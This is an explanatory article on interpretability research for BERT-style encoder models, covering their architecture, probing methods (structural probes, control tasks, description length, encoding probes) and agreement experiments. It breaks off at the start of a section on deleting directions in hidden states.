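# Interpretability methods for encoder-based language models

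## What encoder-based language models compute and what there is to explain

An encoder-based language model is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each word or word piece in it. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Later ones include RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. Other software uses their vectors to classify texts, mark names and addresses, or find the documents closest to a query. Interpretability research tries to find out what information the vectors contain, which inputs it comes from, and which parts of it affect the output. Much of this research has used BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions of BERT.

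### One sentence through BERT-base

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", the special token [MASK] stands for a hidden word. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Each word here is common enough to be a single token. The tokeniser also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end, bringing the total to eleven tokens. [SEP] marks the boundary when the input is a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage. [CLS] corresponds to no word, and classifiers use its final vector as a summary of the whole input.

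Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) computes this vector as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for the segment (first or second text) it belongs to. We write $h_i^{(0)}$ for the starting vector of token $i$, and $h_i^{(l)}$ for the token's hidden state after layer $l$. The starting vector for [MASK] contains no information about the missing verb.

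Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the vector already there, so that a hidden state is a running sum. Attention is the only step in which information moves between tokens. A layer has twelve attention heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the hidden states by three matrices of learned weights, which gives every token a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each (leaving out constant terms and the labels for layer and head):

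$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

$\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and the weights from one token add up to 1. Suppose that for [MASK] the scaled product $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}$ is 2 with "keys", 1 with "cabinet", and −10 with every other token. The exponentials are 7.39 for "keys", 2.72 for "cabinet" and almost zero for the rest, so the weights on "keys" and "cabinet" are 0.73 and 0.27. The head's result at [MASK] is then 0.73 times the value of "keys" plus 0.27 times the value of "cabinet". In an encoder the sums run over every token in the text, whereas a GPT-style decoder leaves out all tokens after $i$.

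The layer joins the twelve results end to end into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another weight matrix and adds the product to $h_i$. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it to the block's input. BERT rescales the vector after each addition, so a contribution from an early layer does not keep its original size.

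By the end the run has produced thirteen hidden states for each of eleven tokens, about 110,000 numbers, none of which comes with a label. The prediction head uses only one of these states directly, the last one at [MASK]. It turns that state into a score $s$ for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For this sentence two of the scores matter:

$$f = s_{\text{are}} - s_{\text{is}}$$

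When $f$ is positive, BERT scores the plural higher than the singular. From here on, $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $f$ is the output to be explained, which can be a score, a difference of scores or a class.

### What training puts into the vectors

BERT's weights come mainly from masked language modelling. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and the model has to restore them from the context on both sides. If $M$ is the set of picked positions, $x_i$ the original token and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text, the loss is

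$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log P(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

The loss is 0.22 when the model gives the right word a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 when it gives it a probability of 0.1. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because [MASK] does not occur when people later use the model. Because the model may have to restore any visible token, training favours hidden states that keep information about their own token as well as its neighbours, which affects what an interpreter can expect to find in them.

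BERT's second training task was next sentence prediction, in which the model uses the final [CLS] state to predict whether the second text in a pair really followed the first. Devlin and colleagues warn that this state is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples of one task. To sort reviews into $K$ classes, an engineer replaces the prediction head with a new matrix $W$ with $K$ rows, computes $f = W h^{(12)}_{\text{[CLS]}}$, and trains $W$ together with the rest of the model. For tagging, the engineer applies the new matrix to the final state of each token. All 110 million weights can change, so a finding about the original BERT may not hold for a fine-tuned copy.

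Instead of fine-tuning BERT, one can freeze it and train only a separate model on its hidden states. Devlin and colleagues tried both methods on finding names of people, places and organisations. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed names and false alarms) of 96.4. Frozen states from the top four layers gave 96.1, the second-to-last layer alone 95.6, the last layer alone 94.9, and the starting vectors 91.0. Most of the information the task needs is thus present before fine-tuning, and the last layer is not the best place to look for it. However, the separate model was a two-layer recurrent network, which could have computed some of that information itself.

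The training task can affect which information a model keeps. DeBERTaV3 was trained by replaced-token detection, in which a small model swaps plausible words into a text and the main model decides whether each token is the original. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *ModernELECTRA* that DeBERTaV3-base scores higher than BERT-base on GLUE, a set of sentence-understanding tests (88.1 against 84.7), but much lower on BEIR, a set of search tests (20.2 against 38.9). They argue that the last layer can discard a token's identity because the task requires only one bit per token from it. Other researchers attribute the gap to DeBERTa's architecture, but that is hard to reconcile with Shtopko and colleagues' observation that DeBERTa models trained by masking do not have it.

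### Newer encoders and where they work

ModernBERT is the most influential redesign so far. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text and code, hid 30% of the tokens instead of BERT's 15%, and dropped next sentence prediction. The base version has 22 layers and 149 million parameters, and each hidden state still has 768 numbers, as in BERT-base. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512.

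Full attention over 8,192 tokens requires about 67 million query–key products per head. In ModernBERT, only every third layer uses full, or global, attention. In the other layers, each token attends within a sliding window of 128 tokens, which cuts the number to about one million. The window makes no difference to an eleven-token sentence. In a long contract, however, a definition on the first page can affect a clause on the tenth only through the global layers or through many short steps across local layers, because the attention weight between the two in any local layer is zero by design.

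ModernBERT rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position (rotary embeddings) instead of adding a position vector at the start, so the effect of position on their product depends on the distance between the tokens. The starting vector therefore holds no position information. It also holds no segment information, because the model doesn't use segment labels (developers' announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT*, 2024). ModernBERT rescales the input to each block rather than the running sum, which makes it easier to split a hidden state into the contributions of separate layers.

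The ModernBERT design has spread quickly. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish encoder, calls it the de facto basis for single-language models, and *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) presents a family of four Polish models. However, in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026), a DeBERTa model with 111 million parameters had the best overall scores, while the ModernBERT models were faster and could process longer texts.

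Encoders remain common in 2026 wherever a system must process every document and query with little compute, although large decoders get most of the public attention. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face on July 9, 2026. Only one of the top ten was a text generator, and most of the rest were compact models for embedding, ranking, encoding or classification. These figures are a rough guide to use because downloads count file requests. Search Engine Roundtable, citing a US court ruling of September 2025, reported that Google has a ranking model named RankEmbed BERT. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which tags personal data in text. Its developers converted a decoder into a tagger with attention in both directions, so the distinction between encoders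 and decoders is no longer sharp.

### Three questions about one verb

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject. The subject of the example is "keys", so the missing word is "are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this sentence in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to show that the task is harder than it looks, because the nearest noun before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. They call an intervening noun of the opposite number an agreement attractor.

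*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) adapted the test to BERT by masking the verb and comparing the scores of its two forms, which amounts to checking the sign of $f$. BERT-base was right on 97% of about 24,000 Wikipedia sentences with one attractor, and on 85% of constructed sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Wikipedia was part of BERT's training data, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, information about grammatical number evidently reaches the output, but the accuracy figures don't show how.

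In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues trained linear probes to tell singular from plural using BERT's hidden states. These probes are small classifiers that take a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a hidden state. At nouns, presumably including both "cabinet" and "keys", they succeeded almost perfectly in every layer. At the masked verb, they detected no number information at the start and nearly complete information by the middle layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how grammatical structure builds up from layer to layer, and places the link between subject and verb around layer 5 in sentences that BERT-base gets right.

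**Which of it does the model use?** To find out, Lasri and colleagues erased the number information from a hidden state in the middle of a run and let the remaining layers continue. The answers differ by layer and by position:

| Layers | Number readable at the subject | Erasing it there harms agreement | Number readable at [MASK] | Erasing it there harms agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | yes | yes | increasingly | no |
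| 7–8 | yes | yes, but less | almost fully | no |
| 10–12 | yes | no | yes | yes |

In the top layers, a probe can still read the grammatical number of "keys" at that word's position, but the choice of verb no longer depends on the information there. That information may serve another purpose, since the prediction head can also be applied at that position to recover the word "keys" itself. The entries for [MASK] in layers 7 and 8 also show that number is present and that erasing it does no harm, but here the most likely reason is that later layers retrieve it again from other tokens. The lack of harm from an erasure is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the erased information.

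Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number information instead of erasing it. Reversing it at every position in layer 8 lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, while reversing it only at the subject lowered accuracy to 57.5%. The effect at the subject was weak because of sentences in which a second word also reveals the number, as "admires" does in "The author that admires the teachers is happy". Where the subject is the only cue, as in the cabinet sentence, reversing the number at the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. All their sentences had a relative clause, so the exact layers may differ for sentences with a prepositional phrase.

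**Which inputs produce it?** Grammatically, only "keys" should matter. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested this in *Does BERT really agree?* by replacing words with random ones of the same category and number, which gives grammatical nonsense such as "The gift in the origins reflects". Accuracy held up in most patterns without an attractor but fell close to chance, 50%, in those with one. Goldberg had earlier measured 81% on nonsense sentences with an attractor, but on only 63 pairs and without separating the grammatical patterns. The later test deserves more weight because it used 10,000 sentences for each pattern. The 2022 paper also replaced one word at a time in natural sentences with an attractor. Replacing the subject made little difference, while replacing the verb, or words just before it in a relative clause, often reduced accuracy more. BERT's choice thus depends partly on familiar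 combinations of words that are grammatically irrelevant.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a tool explains the prediction "are" with a heat map that colours "keys" dark and every other word pale. Most English speakers would find this explanation convincing, which makes it plausible. It is faithful only if it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and the nonsense sentences give some reason to doubt that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers must evaluate the two properties separately. They warn that when a model predicts whether someone will reoffend, a judge could mistake a plausible explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

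Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model even though every heat map would be unfaithful to it.

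The remaining tests rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. All three are open to doubt. Two BERTs trained from different seeds could make the same predictions on every test sentence through different computations, and a different explanation could then be correct for each. The independence assumption fails when words act in combination, as they seem to in the agreement test.

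An explanation simplifies the model, so the two nearly always diverge on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness by degree, for a particular model, task and range of inputs. For example, a heat map that highlights the subject might be faithful enough for BERT on simple sentences but misleading when a noun like "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb.

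## Reading information out of hidden states with probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of a word or sentence from another model's hidden states. For example, a probe can predict whether a noun is singular or plural from BERT's hidden states. To build one, a researcher first freezes BERT's weights, because training the probe could otherwise change the hidden states it is meant to test. The researcher then runs BERT over labelled sentences and stores each noun's hidden state at one layer with its label. The probe is trained on most of these pairs and tested on sentences held back from training.

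A linear probe computes

$$P(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $W$ has one row for each possible label $y$, and $b$ is a vector of constants. With two labels, the probe places a flat boundary in the 768-dimensional space and checks on which side a hidden state falls. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more non-linear layers, so its boundaries can curve. Researchers usually repeat the procedure at every layer to see where a property becomes readable. For example, *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) trains a separate linear probe on each layer of four BERT-type models to trace an Italian construction in which a preposition joins two nouns.

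A high score means that a probe of this kind can extract the property. Hewitt points out in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that this is only a proxy for whether the model has learned the property. Testing whether the model also uses the property requires changing the hidden states.

### Parse trees as distances

Many linguistic properties are relations between words rather than labels on single words. A dependency tree, for example, links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" attaches to "are", "to" attaches to "keys", and "cabinet" attaches to "to". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 between "keys" and "are" but 3 between "cabinet" and "are", although "cabinet" is right next to the verb. A model with access to these distances could find the subject by taking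 the noun closest to the verb in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain such distances. The ordinary distance between two hidden states will not do, because it also reflects meaning, position and everything else in the vectors. Their structural probe therefore learns a matrix $B$ that keeps only the part of the space relevant to the tree:

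$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = (B(h_i - h_j))^\top (B(h_i - h_j))$$

A small example shows why the distance is squared. Suppose $B$ sends "keys" to the point (0, 0, 0), "are" to (1, 0, 0), "to" to (0, 1, 0) and "cabinet" to (0, 1, 1). Each link is at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the tree distance, and the squared distances between the other pairs also match their tree distances. The unsquared distance from "are" to "cabinet" would be about 1.73. Hewitt and Manning say they used squared distances because they worked better in practice.

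They trained $B$ on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-made parses. If $d_T$ is the tree distance and $|s|$ the length of sentence $s$, training minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

For a new sentence, a program computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The main score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction. A second probe learns a map $B$ so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector, $\|Bh_i\|^2$, matches the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest depth should be the root, usually the main verb.

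Several of the comparisons use ELMo, an older model that reads text in both directions with recurrent layers instead of attention.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correlation with true distances | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
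| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative baseline because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. The probe still recovers 59.8% of the links from it, and 20 percentage points more from BERT-base. The probe also needs only a small part of the space, since letting $B$ map to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain.

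However, all the baselines with vectors use ELMo's, so none of them is an untrained BERT. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) compares trained and untrained BERT without training a probe. Its method hides one word, then a second, and takes the resulting change in BERT's state for the first word as the strength of the link between the two. When only links with the right direction were counted, trained BERT scored 41.7 points above a BERT with random weights on short newspaper sentences and 31.5 points above it on a second collection. On the same measure, trained BERT had only a modest advantage over a simple chain of words, so the trees this method produces without supervision are rough.

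Hewitt's blog post tests the probe on agreement attractors, using four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large kept subject and verb close in all four, although it also attached "the" to a verb, an error no parser would make. The verb was visible in these sentences, so the test is easier than predicting a masked one. Researchers still use the structural probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) extends it to other tokenisers and scores each type of grammatical link separately, since an overall percentage can hide large differences between them.

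### Whether BERT's layers form a pipeline

Before neural encoders, language software often worked in stages. It tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, identified names, worked out semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally resolved coreference, such as which person "she" refers to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) argued that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order. For each of eight labelling tasks, a probe received only the hidden states of the words in question and had to predict the label, for example the relation between a verb and a noun phrase.

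They located each task with two averages. For the first, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights $s^{(l)}$, which add up to 1, together with its own:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{L} s^{(l)} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l \, s^{(l)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $L$ is the number of layers. For the second average, they trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(l)}$ is the improvement in F1 score from adding layer $l$, then

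$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, \Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

Suppose a probe on a three-layer encoder scores 60, 80, 85 and 90 as it gains access to layers 0 to 3. The improvements are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 30 = 1.5. This calculation excludes the 60 points the probe scores from the starting vectors (layer 0) alone.

By both averages, part-of-speech tagging came first in BERT-large, followed by phrase structure, dependency links, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base gave roughly the same order. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role had become clear. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and warned that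 finding a pattern with a probe does not show how BERT uses it.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, applied statistical tests to these results. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity did not (0.319, well within chance for so few tasks). One problem is that the centre of gravity is an average, so it can suggest that a task depends on a particular layer when it does not. If a probe weights BERT-large's layers 0 to 24 equally, the centre of gravity is 12, the same as for a task that depends on layer 12 alone. Niu and colleagues found that the weights for the three most semantic tasks were spread out in this way. In six of the eight tasks, the largest improvement came from the first layer.

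Niu and colleagues also reanalysed an influential study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), which had placed surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Accuracy on surface properties such as sentence length did peak early, but accuracy on all three syntactic tasks and four of the five tasks labelled semantic peaked in layers 6 to 9. For verb tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 points. The labels are also debatable, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, because tense and subject number are arguably grammatical.

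For each sentence, the GridLoc probe learns how much weight to put on each layer and each token. When it was trained on BERT-base with 20 seeds, the preferred layer changed with the seed, the sentence and the length of training. The preferred token was much more stable, and for identifying the subject's number it was the subject noun or its plural ending. The rank correlation between preferred layer and pipeline order was 0.503 across all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. One weakness of GridLoc is that it treats attention weights as a measure of importance, which other researchers dispute.

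The two studies support a modest version of the claim, that a probe needs fewer layers on average to identify a part of speech than to resolve a pronoun. They do not show that BERT processes syntax in one group of layers and meaning in another. Part of the order may come from differences in task difficulty, since 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, where the probe's input contains no information about a word's context.

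Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) later found evidence for the pipeline without using a probe. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, they compare the direction of each token's vector with the lengths of all the vectors in the text. They call a token a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way are reliably shorter, and an attracting magnet if they are longer. In the early layers of BERT and four decoders, the repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function words such as "the", and this pattern faded with depth. When they set the early repelling magnets in a fine-tuned BERT to zero, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 91% to below 10%, while sentiment classification suffered little. Removing late attracting magnets had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe's layer average, but the tasks differ in more than syntax and meaning, because a tagger must label every token,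 while a few content words are often enough to determine a review's sentiment.

### When the probe does the work

Suppose every word in the vocabulary has a distinct vector. With enough parameters and examples, a probe could learn a dictionary from vectors to parts of speech, and it would score well even if the model had no notion of a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability directly. In a control task, each word receives one random label and keeps it in every sentence. "Keys" might always be tag 17 and "cabinet" always tag 4. No rule of language connects the words to these labels, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

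$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A large MLP probe might reach 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a linear probe reaches 95% and 70%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, are 7 and 25 points. Because the MLP is 20 points better at memorising random labels, its two-point lead on the real task may be unrelated to what the hidden states encode.

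Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo rather than BERT, using 45 part-of-speech tags. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

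Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity to guess the tag.

A control task detects only one kind of shortcut, memorising word by word. It does not detect when a probe computes the property from other information in the hidden state. When Hewitt and Liang inspected errors, they found that the MLP often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural because of the final -s in "Systems". They suspect that the MLP combined two signals, "looks plural" and "is a name", into a category that ELMo may not represent. Selectivity also has no natural threshold, and it is unhelpful when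 the word itself almost determines the property.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied control tasks, in which each word is given a random label, to 25 models, including BERT-base, BERT-large and DeBERTaV3-large. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, linear probes on English had an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at all depths. Their selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was about 0.4 to 0.6. For a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", accuracy was high in early layers but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations drive the accuracy. But a word's spelling nearly always determines its dictionary form, so the real task also amounts to matching words to labels, and we would expect low selectivity even if the model represented dictionary forms well.

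*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the preference for simple probes altogether. It treats probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $y$ and a hidden state $h$, that is, how far knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $y$:

$$I(y; h) = H(y) - H(y \mid h)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the hidden state $h$ is known, and $H(y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new data can never be lower than $H(y \mid h)$, so the best probe gives the closest estimate of $H(y \mid h)$, however complex the probe is. This argument is correct for the total amount of information. But BERT computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a part of speech than the text does. Training can make that information easier to extract, and the size of the probe matters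 when measuring this.

### Measuring the effort with description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can learn to predict labels from hidden states. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1. However, Bob does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

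The online code pays this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression, both sides train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block. They retrain as more labels arrive. If the blocks are $D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_S$ and there are $K$ kinds of label, the total length in bits is

$$L = |D_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in D_k} \left( -\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_j \mid h_j) \right)$$

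where $|D_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability that the probe gives after training on the first $k-1$ blocks. Take 1,000 nouns, each singular or plural, and a first block of 100. The first block costs 100 bits. If hidden states mark number clearly, a probe trained on 100 examples might give each later label a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe has to memorise nouns one by one, it knows little about those it has not met. At a probability of 0.6 the total is about 763 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy with unlimited data, but the first code is much shorter.

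The variational code explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed for the labels. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits. Training with this objective also removes unnecessary neurons, so the researcher does not have to choose the probe's size by hand.

Like Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov used ELMo. Accuracy and description length differed most clearly at layer 0, which holds word vectors without context. An MLP probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on random labels, so its selectivity was negative, but the description length was 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the random ones. Of the ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the random task, but all ten had a shorter description length for the real one. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's first two contextual layers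 also changed with the random seed, while the first layer always had the shorter description length.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose contextual layers had random weights. Part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, with online code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. For coreference at layer 2, however, the trained model's variational code was slightly longer than the random model's (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), although its online code was shorter (55 against 65 kilobits).

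Description length corrects the main fault of accuracy, which doesn't reflect how hard the property was for the probe to learn. It still depends on the probe and the data, so code lengths from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same type of probe and the same amount of data. A short code for parts of speech may also come from a correlated property, such as the word's identity. Many words are nearly always nouns, so a hidden state that identifies the word makes the tag easy to learn.

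### Predicting hidden states from known properties

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses correlated properties with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from known properties rather than the other way around. If the prediction gets worse when one property is left out, that property accounts for something in the state that the others do not.

For BERT-base they used two groups of properties. The syntactic group contains the part of speech, the type of dependency link, the word's depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the length of the sentence. The lexical group is a list of 100 numbers from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. A linear regression predicts the hidden states of about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. The measure is the unexplained variance on held-out data:

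$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error that remains and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the hidden states. Suppose $UV$ is 0.50 with both groups, 0.55 without syntax, 0.65 without the lexical group and 0.75 without either. Syntax then uniquely contributes 0.05 and the lexical group 0.15. Removing both raises $UV$ by 0.25, so the remaining 0.05 is information that either group could supply. An ordinary probe for parts of speech would count this shared portion as syntax.

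In BERT, removing either the lexical or the syntactic group increased the unexplained variance. Syntax therefore contributes something that static word vectors do not, which is evidence against the suspicion that probes for syntax only detect word identity. Removing the lexical group had a larger effect than removing the syntactic group, but this ranking is less certain because the lexical group also contains more numbers. In a check on the speech model wav2vec2, cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to 57% of its original size. The syntactic group includes word position, which BERT adds to every starting vector, so some of the group's contribution may have little to do with grammar.

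In a speech experiment from the same study, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2 to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers with fair accuracy, but those sounds contributed almost nothing when the encoding probe reconstructed the hidden states, which depended nearly entirely on the speaker. A probe can therefore read a property that makes up only a tiny part of a representation. That property could still affect the output, since a later layer may respond strongly to a small difference, but the encoding probe does not test for this.

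### The layer order in newer encoders

The three-level picture of BERT still guides research. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) analyzes layer 8 of BERT because the model supposedly shifts there from encoding structure to encoding meaning. The reanalysis by Niu and colleagues makes this a weak reason to examine only one layer.

Newer results partly support these findings. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found that four types of English clause formed their most distinct clusters in layers 3 to 7. *Derivational Probing* found that structural-probe scores for BERT-base and BERT-large levelled off around the middle layers. Earlier studies had found a decline towards the top, but *Derivational Probing* gave its probe a mixture of all layers up to the one being tested, so the probe could still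 use information that later layers had lost. The design of the probe can therefore affect whether syntax seems to fade in the upper layers.

*MoLEx* (2025) probes RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a different training recipe. It reports the familiar order of surface, syntactic and semantic information, except that layer 11, at the top of the model, did well on almost all the probes. In BERT, the best layers for most tasks were lower, so the training recipe alone can change where information is easiest to read.

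Li and Subramani's results fit the three-level account less well. That account places inflection near the bottom, but probes could read it throughout BERT and DeBERTa. Word identity did fade, and it faded faster in the encoders than in the decoders. The encoder average may exaggerate this loss for encoders trained by masking, because it includes DeBERTaV3, whose training task does little to preserve word identity in the last layer.

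There is little evidence on ModernBERT. Shen and colleagues ran their encoding probe on BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT and found similar curves for all three after adjusting for the number of layers. The balance between lexical and syntactic information therefore seems similar in ModernBERT despite its redesign. The experiment did not compare tasks such as tagging and coreference, so it did not test the pipeline order. Separate probes for those tasks on long documents would be a better test, because ModernBERT can pass information directly between distant words only in every third layer.

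## Testing what the model uses by changing its hidden states

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can detect, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run and measure the effect on the output. In BERT's top layers, for example, a probe can still detect that "keys" is plural, but erasing this information there no longer affects the choice between "is" and "are".

### Why decodable information can be unused

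A probe's accuracy depends only on the hidden states and their labels, so replacing all the weights in the later layers with random numbers would not change it. But a hidden state affects the model's output only through those layers. If they do not use the differences between hidden states that the probe relies on, the probe will succeed even though the property it predicts does not affect the output.

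Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and the rest of the model computes $f = 3h_2$. A probe that reads $h_1$ can always tell whether the noun is plural, but changing $h_1$ never changes $f$. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network of this kind to show that probes cannot measure causal effects.

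Hidden states in real encoders can contain information that later layers don't use, for several reasons. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a property that an early layer used can remain in the state afterwards. A property may also be readable only because it correlates with another that the model does use.

The reverse inference is safer, because a model cannot use information that a hidden state lacks. But a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing, since the later layers are non-linear and may extract information that the probe cannot.

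### Deleting a direction

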